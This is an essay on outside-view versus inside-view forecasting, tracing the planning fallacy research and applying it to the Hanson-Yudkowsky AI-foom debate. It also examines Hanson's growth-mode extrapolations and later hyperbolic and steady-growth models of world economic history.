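# Outside View and Inside View in the Debate over AI Risk

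## Two ways to forecast, and the people who argued over them

A forecaster who takes the outside view predicts that a case will end as similar cases have, setting aside its particular details. One who takes the inside view works from those details and a model of how the case will unfold. Psychologists drew the distinction to explain why people misjudge how long their own projects will take. It later entered the debate over AI risk, largely through a long argument between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson prefers to forecast AI from the record of earlier economic change, while Yudkowsky reasons about what a machine able to improve itself would do and reaches much more alarming conclusions.

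The distinction between the inside and outside views is older than those names. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, trace it to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who in 1979 separated "singular" information, about the task at hand, from "distributional" information, about how long similar tasks had taken. Dan Lovallo, who studies business decisions, recalls in McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'* that he and Kahneman came up with the terms "inside view" and "outside view" around 1993. That year they published *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, an article on risk-taking in which they argued that decision makers treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. One of their examples came from Kahneman's own working life.

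### The curriculum team

In 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a course on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. The work had been going well for about a year when, at a meeting, he asked everyone to write down how many months it would take to have a complete draft ready for the Ministry of Education. The answers, including his own, ranged from 18 to 30 months.

Kahneman then asked one member, an expert in curriculum development, how long other teams building a curriculum from scratch had taken to finish from the stage this team had reached. (Kahneman's later retelling, excerpted in *McKinsey Quarterly*, identifies the expert as Seymour Fox.) The expert said that about 40% of those teams had given up, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. Kahneman asked whether this team had any advantage over the others. The expert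 thought not, and said it was if anything slightly below average in resources and potential.

The people in the room were professionals in the logic of forecasting, and none of them disputed that the figures were relevant. But the team dropped the subject and carried on. According to the passage Yudkowsky reproduced in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* (2007), they finished some eight years later, which was more than three times the longest estimate on the slips and within the expert's range.

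In Kahneman's story, the estimates on the slips of paper were inside views, because each person projected forward from the pace so far and the chapters still to write. The expert's answer was an outside view. The other curriculum teams were its reference class, the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new one. The 40% was a base rate, the frequency of an outcome within the reference class. Writers on the subject also call this procedure "reference class forecasting." Many of them have since used "outside view" much more broadly, but it originally meant forecasting from a reference class, as the expert did when Kahneman asked him.

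The expert knew the statistics before anyone asked, though in the later retelling he remarks that he had never realised what they implied. Choosing which past cases to use for comparison was also easy, because nobody in the room proposed an alternative, such as textbooks in general or other projects run by psychologists. But the anecdote is weak evidence, because it concerns one project, and the record of past cases came from one man's memory, with no count of how many teams he had in mind.

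### The planning-fallacy experiments

Kahneman and Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's confidence that their own project will go to plan, even though they know that most similar projects have run late. Buehler and colleagues found firmer evidence of it in five laboratory studies with Canadian students.

The first followed 37 psychology students who were near the end of an honours thesis. Their best estimates for submitting averaged 33.9 days. Those who finished took 55.5 days on average, and only 29.7% of the whole group met their own dates. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could, the students predicted an average of 48.6 days, and fewer than half met even those dates. Their inside views still predicted fairly well who would finish sooner and who later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

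The researchers had another group of students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school assignment. About 71% of their thoughts concerned plans for the work and how it would progress, 7% concerned past experience of any kind, and 3% concerned possible obstacles. When asked, the students could remember being late before, but they blamed one-off causes more for their own lateness than for a friend's. A one-off cause gives no reason to expect another delay, so a student could acknowledge every past delay without changing the forecast.

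The fourth study tested a remedy for this. In it, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and the computer logged when they finished. A control group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how earlier assignments had gone. The third group recalled them too, then worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habit, and described a plausible way that could happen.

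| Group in the fourth study | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error, early or late | Finished by own date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 days | 29.3% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 days | 38.1% |
| Recalled them and tied them to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 days | 60.0% |

Remembering the past made no significant difference to the predictions. Relating the past to the present task removed the optimism, but the typical error did not change, because guesses that had mostly been too early were now as likely to be too late. Copying their past record would not have served the students well either. They remembered finishing such assignments about a day before the deadline, but they finished this one nearly three days before a one-week deadline and about five days before a two-week one. In the fifth study, observers predicted when somebody else would finish.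 They relied more on the person's past and erred in the opposite direction, expecting the work to take longer than it did.

Two other results from the same line of research became standard examples in the argument about AI. In one study, people who described where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected on average to finish more than a week before Christmas. A group that made no such plans expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so planning in detail made the forecasts less accurate without making people finish sooner. In the other study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they said one day before the deadline. The essay figures reached the AI debate through Yudkowsky's *Planning Fallacy* (2007),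 which takes them from a later review by Buehler's group. They support the outside view more strongly than the tutorial study does, because the students' own record would have predicted the result exactly.

Together, the experiments are good evidence that people tend to be too optimistic when forecasting their own routine work, and that looking at their past record can correct this. The conditions suited the method. A student has already handed in dozens of similar assignments, and the forecasts covered days or weeks, a couple of months at most, after which anyone could check whether the work was finished. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, likened this kind of forecast to drawing one more ball from a barrel that has already yielded a great many. Past assignments are as similar to the next one as they are to each other, and roughly the same forces act on all of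 them, so the forecaster can predict the outcome without knowing what those forces are. He saw no comparable set of past cases for self-improving AI.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the 2008 debate

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University and was for some years a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He analyzes a new technology by looking at growth rates, competition between firms, and how fast know-how leaks between them.

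Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that published a book on the debate in 2013. He studies self-improving AI and "Friendly AI", his term for a system whose ultimate values, and therefore eventual behaviour, are benevolent.

Both men wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human judgment, where the planning fallacy was well known. Yudkowsky accepted the outside view as a cure for it. In a 2007 post, he used the essay result to show how powerful the method was. He recommended asking how long similar projects had taken and ignoring what was special about the present one, provided it was broadly similar to a class of earlier projects. In June 2008 Hanson applied the method to a much larger question, using a handful of earlier jumps in the growth rate to project the next. He expected people to object that this case was exceptional,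 much as dot-com enthusiasts had claimed that the old rules no longer applied, and he advised keeping "an open mind, but a wary open mind" about such claims.

The full debate followed late that year in a long series of blog posts, including guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, along with a transcript of a debate the two held in person in 2011. Their subject was the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI improving AI. A system that can do the work of AI researchers can help build a better system, which may be even quicker at building the next. "Foom", a word for the sound of something taking off, usually means an intelligence explosion that happens inside a single project. This matters for risk because firms and countries that advance together act as checks on one another.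 If a single project leaves everyone else behind, that check is gone, and a great deal depends on its system's values.

Hanson opened with a parable about a company called UberTool that is seeking investment. The company has a set of tools that are useful for improving one another, and it plans to improve them in private, round after round, until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team had dispersed without coming close to displacing anyone. Hanson asked why, if UberTool is implausible,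 the same story should be reasonable when the tools are AI minds.

This looks like an outside view, since Hanson answers a proposal about the future with the fate of a similar one in the past, but he also offered a causal theory of how tools improve to explain why Engelbart's lead came to so little. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights on top of the few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky countered with his own causal theory, which focused on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further growth and how much early gains make later ones easier. He thought these factors explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

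So the two methods do not divide neatly between the two men. When Yudkowsky complained in 2010 that people used the outside view to shut down argument, Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent far more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people who took them up, and that his responses had gone well beyond his one projection from growth statistics. He also described inside and outside viewing as a continuum along which forecasters rely on different kinds of abstraction. He wrote that forecasters towards the outside end rely on surface features that people have long found useful, while those towards the inside end rely on concepts about inner workings, joined by longer chains of inference.

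It helps to separate claims about AI from claims about forecasting. "One AI project could improve itself without much help from the rest of the economy" is a claim about AI itself, or an object-level claim. "Long chains of reasoning about machines that nobody has built deserve less trust than statistics from the past" is a claim about how to forecast. Either could be a crux, meaning a point that would change at least one side's conclusion if it were settled. People can argue for years over a point that isn't a crux, when neither side would change its forecast if it lost the point.

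Hanson and Yudkowsky may disagree because they use different forecasting methods or because they hold different beliefs about AI. If method is the main cause, persuading either to adopt the other's method should bring their forecasts much closer together. But Yudkowsky could accept the outside view and pick different past cases from Hanson's, and Hanson could reason from mechanisms and still hold that improvement needs a whole economy behind it. Their disagreement would then be over particular claims about AI, and the distinction between inside and outside views would describe it without explaining it.

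## Hanson's forecast from past growth transitions

Hanson's June 2008 projection went back to a paper he had begun ten years earlier, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998). In it he described the economic history of the world as a few long periods of steady growth, which he called growth modes, each more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Within a growth mode, the world economy grows at one exponential rate, so its doubling time stays the same. Hanson concluded that if another growth mode arrives and resembles the earlier ones, the world economy may start to double every few weeks at some point within about a century.

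He revised the paper several times up to December 2000, changing its numbers along the way. The May 2000 version gives the whole calculation.

### The world-product series

World product is the market value of everything that people produce. Economists had estimated it for only the last century or two before the economic historian Brad DeLong (1998) used population estimates to extend the series back to a million BC. For most of history, extra output fed extra people and income per person stayed close to subsistence, so population is a rough guide to output. Hanson adopted DeLong's series and expressed world product as the number of people it could support at a subsistence income.

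The oldest figures are the weakest. For the time before 10,000 BC, DeLong had relied on one author's speculations from 1960. Hanson replaced them with two more recent population estimates: about ten thousand people in 2 million BC, and about half a million at some time between 1 million and 500,000 BC, which he entered as 750,000 BC. Those two points, out of 54 in his series, cover nearly two million years. The population figures after 10,000 BC are better, though their compilers, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, claimed little accuracy for the earlier ones. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* quotes their joke that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

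The modern figures also depend on a large judgment call. DeLong estimated that about three-quarters of world spending now goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. To allow for this, he multiplied the growth in output per person since then by four, a choice he described as somewhat arbitrary. Spread evenly over two centuries, the adjustment adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. Hanson used the adjusted series. DeLong also published a series without the adjustment, which AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses.

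### Two curves through the same data

Hanson first tried modeling world product as a sum of exponentials, each doubling at its own constant rate. A fast-growing term can start out too small to notice, but it eventually overtakes the slower ones, and the sum then grows at close to that term's rate. He chose the terms that minimized the squared errors in the logarithm of world product, so a 10% error in 5000 BC counts the same as a 10% error in 1990. With four terms, the average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for a hyperbola, the other curve that researchers have often fitted to this history.

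Two of the four terms look like hunting and farming, and the last looks like modern industry. The remaining term, between farming and industry, has a doubling time of 58 years. Hanson had no good interpretation of it and thought it was there only because the industrial revolution was too gradual for a plain sum to reproduce in one step.

His second curve deals with this by allowing each transition to be sharp or gradual. It uses a formula that economists call CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution", which combines an old mode x and a new mode y like this:

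C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The power a controls how abruptly the new mode takes over. When a is 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. When a is very large, C is effectively the larger of x and y, and growth switches to the faster rate almost instantly. As a falls towards zero, the transition becomes arbitrarily slow. The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the growth rates of x and y, and the new mode's weight is y^a / (x^a + y^a). When a is small, y must therefore be many times larger than x before its growth rate dominates.

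The fit with three exponentials and two powers had an average error of 1.7%. The table shows both fits, and includes the growth of the largest animal brains over the last 550 million years as a reference mode before hunting.

| Growth mode | Doubling time, sum fit | Became largest, sum fit | Doubling time, CES fit | Became largest, CES fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | 34 million years | 550 million BC |
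| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| (no clear interpretation) | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The farming transition was sharp, with a power of 2.4. Hanson took this as a sign that farming replaced hunting, since the two competed for the same land and labour. The power for the industrial transition was only 0.094. He took this to mean that industry and farming helped each other, because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology was often used in farming.

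With such a small power, the formula's weight on industry takes over 400 years to climb from 10% to 90%, from roughly 1800 to the 2230s, so in this fit the industrial revolution is only about half finished. This is why the CES fit can have an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years when the economy of 2000 was doubling about every 15, and why industry doesn't become the larger part until 2020. On the mailing list where Hanson announced an earlier draft, Hal Finney asked whether farming could really still be outproducing industry, and doubted that industry could keep doubling every 6.3 years (Finney 2000, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*). In his May version, Hanson acknowledges the first problem and says that much of the non-farm economy would have to count as part of the "old" mode.

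A doubling time of 6.3 years is growth of about 12% a year. A commenter on *Phase transitions and AGI*, a LessWrong post that defends the idea of distinct growth modes, pointed out that growth has apparently slowed since 1960, while Hanson's curve has it speeding up towards 12%. The post's author replied that the curve dates industry late because it is fitted to the whole world, and the industrial revolution reached different countries at different times. That may well be right, but it also removes the reason for believing the 6.3-year figure, which is the starting point for Hanson's best-known forecast.

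### From past speed-ups to the next one

Hanson assumed that the size of each speed-up is a random draw from a fixed distribution, so past speed-ups are a sample of what the next one could be. He measured each by how many times the doubling time halved. In the CES fit, the doubling time fell from 224,000 years under hunting to 909 under farming, a factor of 246, or 7.9 halvings. A speed-up of the same size would cut the industrial doubling time from 6.3 years, about 329 weeks, to 1.3 weeks.

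| Past transition | Halvings, sum fit | Next doubling time, starting from 15 years | Halvings, CES fit | Next doubling time, starting from 6.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brains to hunting | 7.2 | 0.1 years | 7.3 | 2.1 weeks |
| Hunting to farming | 8.1 | 0.05 years | 7.9 | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to the 58-year term | 3.9 | 1 year | | |
| 58-year term to industry | 1.9 | 4 years | | |
| Farming to industry | | | 7.2 | 2.3 weeks |

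Hanson preferred the CES fit and remarked on how precise its answer was. The longest of its three doubling times is less than twice the shortest. In the sum fit, the doubling times range from under three weeks to four years, a factor of 80, though even the longest would mean growth several times faster than today's.

The two curves fit the data about equally well. Both have eight adjustable numbers, and the total squared error of the CES fit is only 8.5% smaller. The LessWrong commenter thought eight was a huge number for a series like this and was not surprised that the curves follow it closely. The forecasts differ almost entirely because one fit treats the industrial revolution as two modest speed-ups and the other treats it as a single large one. Even if it counts as one transition, the result depends on where that transition ends. Going from a doubling time of about 900 years to the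 15 years that the economy had actually reached is a 60-fold speed-up, and another of the same size would bring the doubling time down to three months.

The close agreement among the CES speed-ups also depends partly on the choice of early data. In the tables Finney quoted from the March 2000 version, which still used the older population figures, the first speed-up in the CES fit was only 3.4 halvings. Applied to a doubling time of 6.3 years, that would give a new doubling time of about seven months. Two months later, Hanson had replaced the prehistoric population figures, which were guesses, and put animal brains before hunting. He had reasons for both changes, but together they raised the first speed-up to 7.3 halvings, in line with the other two.

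Hanson's wording changed along with his numbers. In June 1998, he announced his first results in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, giving a doubling time between one month and four years. In the March 2000 version, he warned that "the data I've used are questionable, the model vastly oversimplified". In May, he found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century. By December, he wrote in the abstract that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time measured in days. The December wording is the fairest because the answer varies so much with the curve and the early data.

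### The date, and a test from 1900

Hanson used the same method to date the next transition, this time counting how many times world product doubled during each mode. In the CES fit, it doubled 8.9 times during hunting and 7.6 times during farming. Industry had already passed nine doublings, so the next mode should have arrived in 1976 if industry were to last for as many doublings as farming, or in 1996 if it were to last for as many as hunting. If industry were to last for 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did, the date would be 2072. The sum fit gave 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. When Hanson counted only the doublings of the leading term, the CES dates became 2067, 2075 and 2120.

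"Within the next century" is a fair summary of these dates, but they support little beyond that. Three of them had already passed when Hanson wrote. In a 2004 essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he gave an outer limit of about seventy years and a new doubling time of seven to sixteen days.

He also tested the curves by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts for the twentieth century with what happened. World product grew 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. The sum fit predicted 35-fold growth. The CES fit predicted 22-fold, mainly because it put industry's takeover in about 2060 instead of 2020. But its estimate of the industrial doubling time barely changed, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3. Hanson concluded that the method is better at estimating growth rates than dates.

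So the curve Hanson preferred did worse at forecasting the century, and the curve that did better allows the next doubling time to be anywhere between three weeks and four years. The test was also easier than Hanson's actual forecast, because the industrial revolution was well under way by 1900 and the curves only had to continue an acceleration already in the data. Hanson wanted to forecast a growth mode that had not yet appeared. A comparable test would stop the data at about 1700 and try to predict the industrial revolution, and at that date the series contained only one earlier transition in world product to learn from.

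### AI as the cause of the next transition

Hanson's growth series contains nothing about AI. He arrived at AI by asking what could make the whole economy grow so much faster, and gave his answer in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in June 2008. He argued from diminishing returns that even a spectacular improvement in farming, mining, energy, transport or construction would do little for the total, because each is a small share of a rich economy. But about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly on wages, so a machine that could do most of what workers do would affect nearly everything.

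Machines have replaced workers for centuries without any such explosion. Hanson's explanation is that machines have so far taken over some tasks and made human work on the remaining ones more valuable, which leaves growth limited by the number of people. Once machines can do nearly all the tasks, that limit goes. He gave three reasons to expect much faster growth from then on:

- A factory can turn out machine workers far faster than parents and schools can raise human ones.
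- The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so the cost of making a worker would start to fall at that speed.
- More use of computers, and more money spent on developing them, would make computers themselves improve faster.

Hanson wrote that machines as good as humans at most important mental tasks would be enough for his forecast to hold, and that it does not depend on how quickly machine intelligence increases. The machines would not have to become smarter than people or improve themselves. He thought the most likely way to create them was to copy human brains in software. He was forecasting explosive growth in output across a whole economy, which could happen without the intelligence explosion that worried Yudkowsky.

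A new transition would still be fast. In the 2004 essay Hanson supposed that it was as gradual as the industrial revolution, relative to the speed of growth, and that the world economy was growing at 6% a year in 2040. Growth might then be 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. Wages would fall with the price of machines, and he warned that people who owned nothing but their labour could starve if they waited for proof before making other arrangements.

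The magazine article gives a new doubling time of "a week to a month", after a speed-up of 60 to 250 times from about 15 years. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives between three weeks and three months. The shorter range requires starting from the CES fit's doubling time of 6.3 years, which implies faster growth than the world economy had ever reached.

The argument about labour is an inside view, a model of how machine workers would affect growth. Hanson needed it because the historical pattern alone seemed "crazy" to him without at least a sketch of a cause. His earlier model, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), was based on the supply of and demand for investment capital, and it put the move to a fast mode roughly a century and a half away. Finney, reposting the 2004 essay, quoted an earlier conclusion of Hanson's that a single new technology was unlikely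 to push the economy quickly into very high growth, and wondered how the two could be reconciled. Hanson's inside views of economic growth did not all agree, and he relied on the one that matched the historical pattern.

### From fast growth to no runaway project

Hanson applied the growth record to the debate over AI risk in a blog post published the same month, *Outside View of Singularity*. He counted four past transitions (the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and repeated the forecast of a doubling time between a week and a month. In response to the fear that an AI in somebody's basement might take over the world within weeks, he wrote that an outside view suggests "only a moderate amount of inequality" in the next transition.

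The second conclusion does not follow from the first. World product adds up everyone's output, so the series would look the same whether a thousand firms shared in the new growth or one project captured all of it. Hanson's evidence here was a separate observation, that those who adopted a new growth mode early gained less of an advantage each time. Britain started the industrial revolution but did not pull very far ahead of the rest of Western Europe. He offered three explanations:

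- Fewer generations fit into each doubling time than before. If a head start lasts for some fixed fraction of a doubling time, there are now fewer generations in which the leaders can multiply at the expense of the rest.
- People have become better at sharing information. Where a group cannot copy a useful discovery, the discovery can spread only if the group that made it displaces the others.
- Economies depend on one another over larger areas, which makes it harder for a small group to displace its trading partners.

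The first of these explanations is the most doubtful for AI. Assuming human generations of 25 years, a doubling under farming took about 36 generations and a doubling today takes less than one, but software can be copied in minutes. Hanson conceded that this explanation is sensitive to changes in the length of a generation, and relied on the other two, which he considered robust trends. A commenter on the post disputed the second, arguing that others could soon see and copy the methods of farmers and manufacturers, whereas a company that keeps its AI on its own server gives rivals very little to study.

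Whether AI know-how would leak in this way is an object-level question, and Hanson and Yudkowsky went on to argue about it at length. Hanson presented the claim that it would as part of an outside view, but he had much less evidence for it than for his growth rates. He at least fit curves to world product to estimate those rates, whereas his post gives no measurements of how much early adopters gained, only a trend across four cases and three suggested causes.

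Hanson expected people to object that AI would be an exception, and he attributed this objection to habit. People prefer inside views even after a warning, he wrote, partly because inside views let them show off what they know. This plausibly explains why someone might exaggerate how special a case is, but it doesn't help identify which cases really are special, and by the usual standards Hanson's own forecast needs an exception. World output had grown at a fairly steady rate from 1950 to 2003, as he noted in the magazine article, and no single technology had affected it much. An economist who used only those decades as the reference class would predict more of the same, but Hanson reached a different forecast because he went back two million years.

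### Three or four cases

The obvious objection is that the sample is tiny. World product has gone through only two transitions, to farming and to industry. The third transition in the table compares growth in the size of animal brains with growth in human numbers, and Hanson acknowledged that the two are not directly comparable. In the magazine article, he raised the possible number of eras to five by including the expansion of the universe, and called the earliest ones "very speculative".

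If Hanson is right that every speed-up is an independent draw from the same distribution, then after three draws the next is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in size. There is therefore a 50% chance that it will be either larger than all three or smaller than all three. Even if everything else in the CES fit is correct, the next doubling time is as likely to fall outside the range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks as inside it, and three cases are too few to show how far outside it might fall.

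The cases may also be too unlike one another, and too unlike AI, for the assumption to hold. In Yudkowsky's comparison, a student's past assignments all came from the same kind of process, whereas the evolution of brains, the spread of farming and the rise of industry had different causes and mechanisms. Holden Karnofsky, who used long-run growth in his own argument that this century could be the most important in history, wrote in *A note on historical economic growth* that there are no very strong reasons to expect growth modes to follow any particular pattern, but he still thought Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess. Other writers would choose different past cases, which leads to the kind of dispute that Yudkowsky called "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*.

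Hanson did not claim that the sample was good, but he replied that the earlier transitions are among the few concrete guides available, and that people who reason about the details of an unprecedented event forget how quickly their errors accumulate. "We would be fools if we confidently expected all patterns to continue," he wrote in the IEEE Spectrum article, but he thought it "pretty foolish" to ignore them. A forecast of doubling every two weeks sounds absurd, but so would a forecast of today's growth have sounded to a farmer in 1700, or a forecast of farming's growth to a hunter. On this view, a crude outside view is useful, even if inaccurate, as long as it is better than hunches about what growth seems plausible, which would have failed badly before each of the last two transitions.

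Hanson's argument is a good reason to take very fast growth seriously. Growth has sped up enormously at least twice, and a forecaster who rules out a third time because the last century was steady is relying on an even shorter record. The argument is a weaker reason to prefer the growth record to detailed evidence about AI, because a base rate drawn from three or four dissimilar events is much easier to outweigh than one drawn from a student's dozens of past assignments. Another commenter on the LessWrong post argued that there is so little information about the time between transitions that it would not be surprising if observations of AI itself outweighed it. Yudkowsky already accepted that something very fast could happen. He disagreed with Hanson about whether one project could keep the gains to itself, and the world-product series contains no information about that.

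## Other forecasts from the same economic history

Other researchers have fitted different curves to much the same figures Hanson used, and their forecasts range from continued growth at about 2% a year to infinite output in about 2047. Extending a curve like this is trend extrapolation, which counts as an outside view if earlier stretches of economic history serve as the reference class for the next one. By that standard, these forecasts are outside views as much as Hanson's is.

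### Growth that speeds up with size

Growth is hyperbolic when the growth rate itself rises with the size of whatever is growing. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived a rule of this kind from two assumptions. One is that a larger population contains more potential inventors. Since everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. The other comes from Malthus: better technology feeds more people instead of making them richer, so population rises until income per person has fallen back to its old level. Kremer's two growth rates are:

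growth rate of A = g × p

growth rate of p = g × p / (1 − α)

Here p is population, A is the level of technology, g is research productivity per person, and α is the percentage by which output rises when the labour force grows by 1%. If α is two-thirds, population grows three times as fast as technology. Whatever the value of α, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size.

Kremer tested this on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people. He also used evidence that relied much less on the earliest estimates. Rising seas at the end of the ice age cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from one another. By 1500, their levels of technology ranked in the same order as their land areas, and so presumably as their initial populations. The probability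 of this ranking arising by chance is 1 in 24, though with only four regions, other differences between them could explain it.

A quantity that grows this way reaches infinity at a finite date. If the growth rate doubles whenever population doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the current doubling takes 40 years, the next takes 20, then 10, then 5, and infinitely many doublings fit into 80 years. At the rate Kremer estimated, the 1960 population of three billion would have become infinite by about 2023. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had made a similar projection in 1960, presumably as a joke, and arrived at Friday 13 November 2026. That date is now weeks away, but the population growth rate peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Kremer's explanation is that once people become rich enough, they have fewer children as their incomes rise,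 which breaks the link between technology and population.

Output has not slowed as much as population, so later writers applied the idea to output instead. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, did so without an equation in his blog post *Hyperbolic growth*. It lists how long world output took to double, using DeLong's figures without the adjustment for new kinds of goods. The doubling that ended in the year 1000 took a thousand years. The next seven, up to 1975, took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The one after that took 20 years, and the one under way when he wrote had already lasted longer.

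Christiano still thought that "the smart money" was on acceleration resuming. He sketched a future in which the economy doubles in ten years, then five, then two, then one, but he had little idea whether this would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. He expected the economy to be doubling every few years at some point within 20 to 80 years. A commenter objected that output had doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from about 6% to 3.5%. The commenter said this seemed unprecedented and suggested that the fastest growth may already be behind us. Christiano had partly anticipated this objection in his post, where he argued that extending forty years of slowing growth is also speculative, and that having lived through a trend only makes extending it "feel more like common sense".

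David Roodman turned the idea into a statistical model for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in 2020. In his model, world product y grows at the rate s × y^B, plus random shocks whose effects carry forward. The constant s sets the pace of growth, and the exponent B controls how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy.

| Exponent B | Growth rate after output doubles | Length of the next doubling | Time needed for all future doublings |
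|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (steady growth) | Unchanged | Same as the current one | Unlimited |
| 0.55 (Roodman's estimate for output) | 1.5 times as high | 68% of the current one | About 3 times the current doubling |
| 1 (Kremer's rule for population) | Twice as high | Half the current one | Twice the current doubling |

Any exponent above zero therefore leads to infinity eventually. Roodman fitted the model to figures from 10,000 BC to 2019, and it predicted infinite output in 2047, give or take 16 years. His colleague Tom Davidson reported in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the same model gives even odds that output is growing by at least 30% a year by 2043. The model gives a chance of only 1 in 10^69 that the explosion never comes, but that figure doesn't account for any doubt about whether the equation is right.

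The pattern can also look more regular than it was. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a blog post about hyperbolic growth, suggests that an ancient Egyptian with modern methods could have predicted infinite output around the early 21st century. But when Roodman reran his fitted model from 10,000 BC, the median date for infinite output was AD 1527. One simulated history reached it by 3000 BC, and others had not reached it by AD 5000.

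Nobody in this debate expects infinite output. Roodman interprets the infinity as a sign that the equation stops working at some point, for instance because real inventions take time to spread. In one variant of his model, fast growth uses up natural resources and output then collapses, so he concluded that the long-run economy is unstable and could either explode or collapse. His interpretation of the infinity is reasonable, but it weakens the forecast. If the equation has to fail before output becomes infinite, the fit to past data does not show whether it will fail when growth reaches 500% a year or whether it already failed around 1960.

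### Steady growth

Many economists start from the much simpler rule that income per person in rich countries grows by about 2% a year. At that rate it doubles every 35 years and would be a little over four times today's level in 2100. The economist Matt Clancy relied on this record in *The Great Inflection?*, his 2023 debate in Asterisk magazine with Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher in economics and computing. Clancy pointed out that American growth has stayed near 2% for more than a century, and that the effects of electricity, the chemical industry and computers are hard to spot on a chart of it.

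This rule cannot have held for long. If incomes had grown 2% a year for the past four centuries, they would have started at less than a two-thousandth of today's level, far below what anyone could live on. The standard theory also does not explain why growth has been steady. In the economist Robert Solow's growth model, technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of how much a society spends on research. Roodman observed that Solow in effect built constant growth into the model.

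Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argued that one theory can explain both why growth has been steady recently and why it accelerated for so long before that. In Kremer's model, more people produce more ideas, which in turn support more people. This loop sped up growth until richer families began to have fewer children. If ideas also get harder to find, a growing population of researchers is only enough to keep growth steady. AI that could do people's work would restore the loop, because extra output could again pay for extra workers. If Davidson is right, whether to extrapolate from the last century or the last ten thousand years depends on whether AI can replace human labour, an object-level question that cannot be settled from the growth record.

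### Whether the early data can decide

The hyperbolic forecast also depends on growth having accelerated for thousands of years. A single burst of acceleration around the industrial revolution would be much weaker evidence of a lasting pattern. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) found very little evidence of a long acceleration. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. When Garfinkel fitted a hyperbolic rule to population data starting in 10,000 BC, the exponent did not rise clearly above zero until he included data up to about 1750. Giving longer periods more weight changed this result, but mainly because of a single figure for the period when farming began.

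He also showed why Kremer's result over the whole series proves less than it seems to. If a population did not grow at all before 1700 and then grew by a steady 2% a year, fitting the hyperbolic rule to its history would also give an exponent above zero, even though the growth rate changed only once.

Garfinkel leaned towards the view that the industrial revolution was a one-off change. It began in Britain, while China, with roughly 30 times as many people, made almost no technical progress in the same period, which would be surprising if population drove invention. Before people could run machines on coal, they got nearly all their energy from plants, as food, fodder and firewood, and this probably limited growth. Modern growth rates also vary enormously between countries for reasons unrelated to size, as North and South Korea show. These are arguments about causes, so Garfinkel's doubts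 about one outside view rest partly on an inside view of the industrial revolution.

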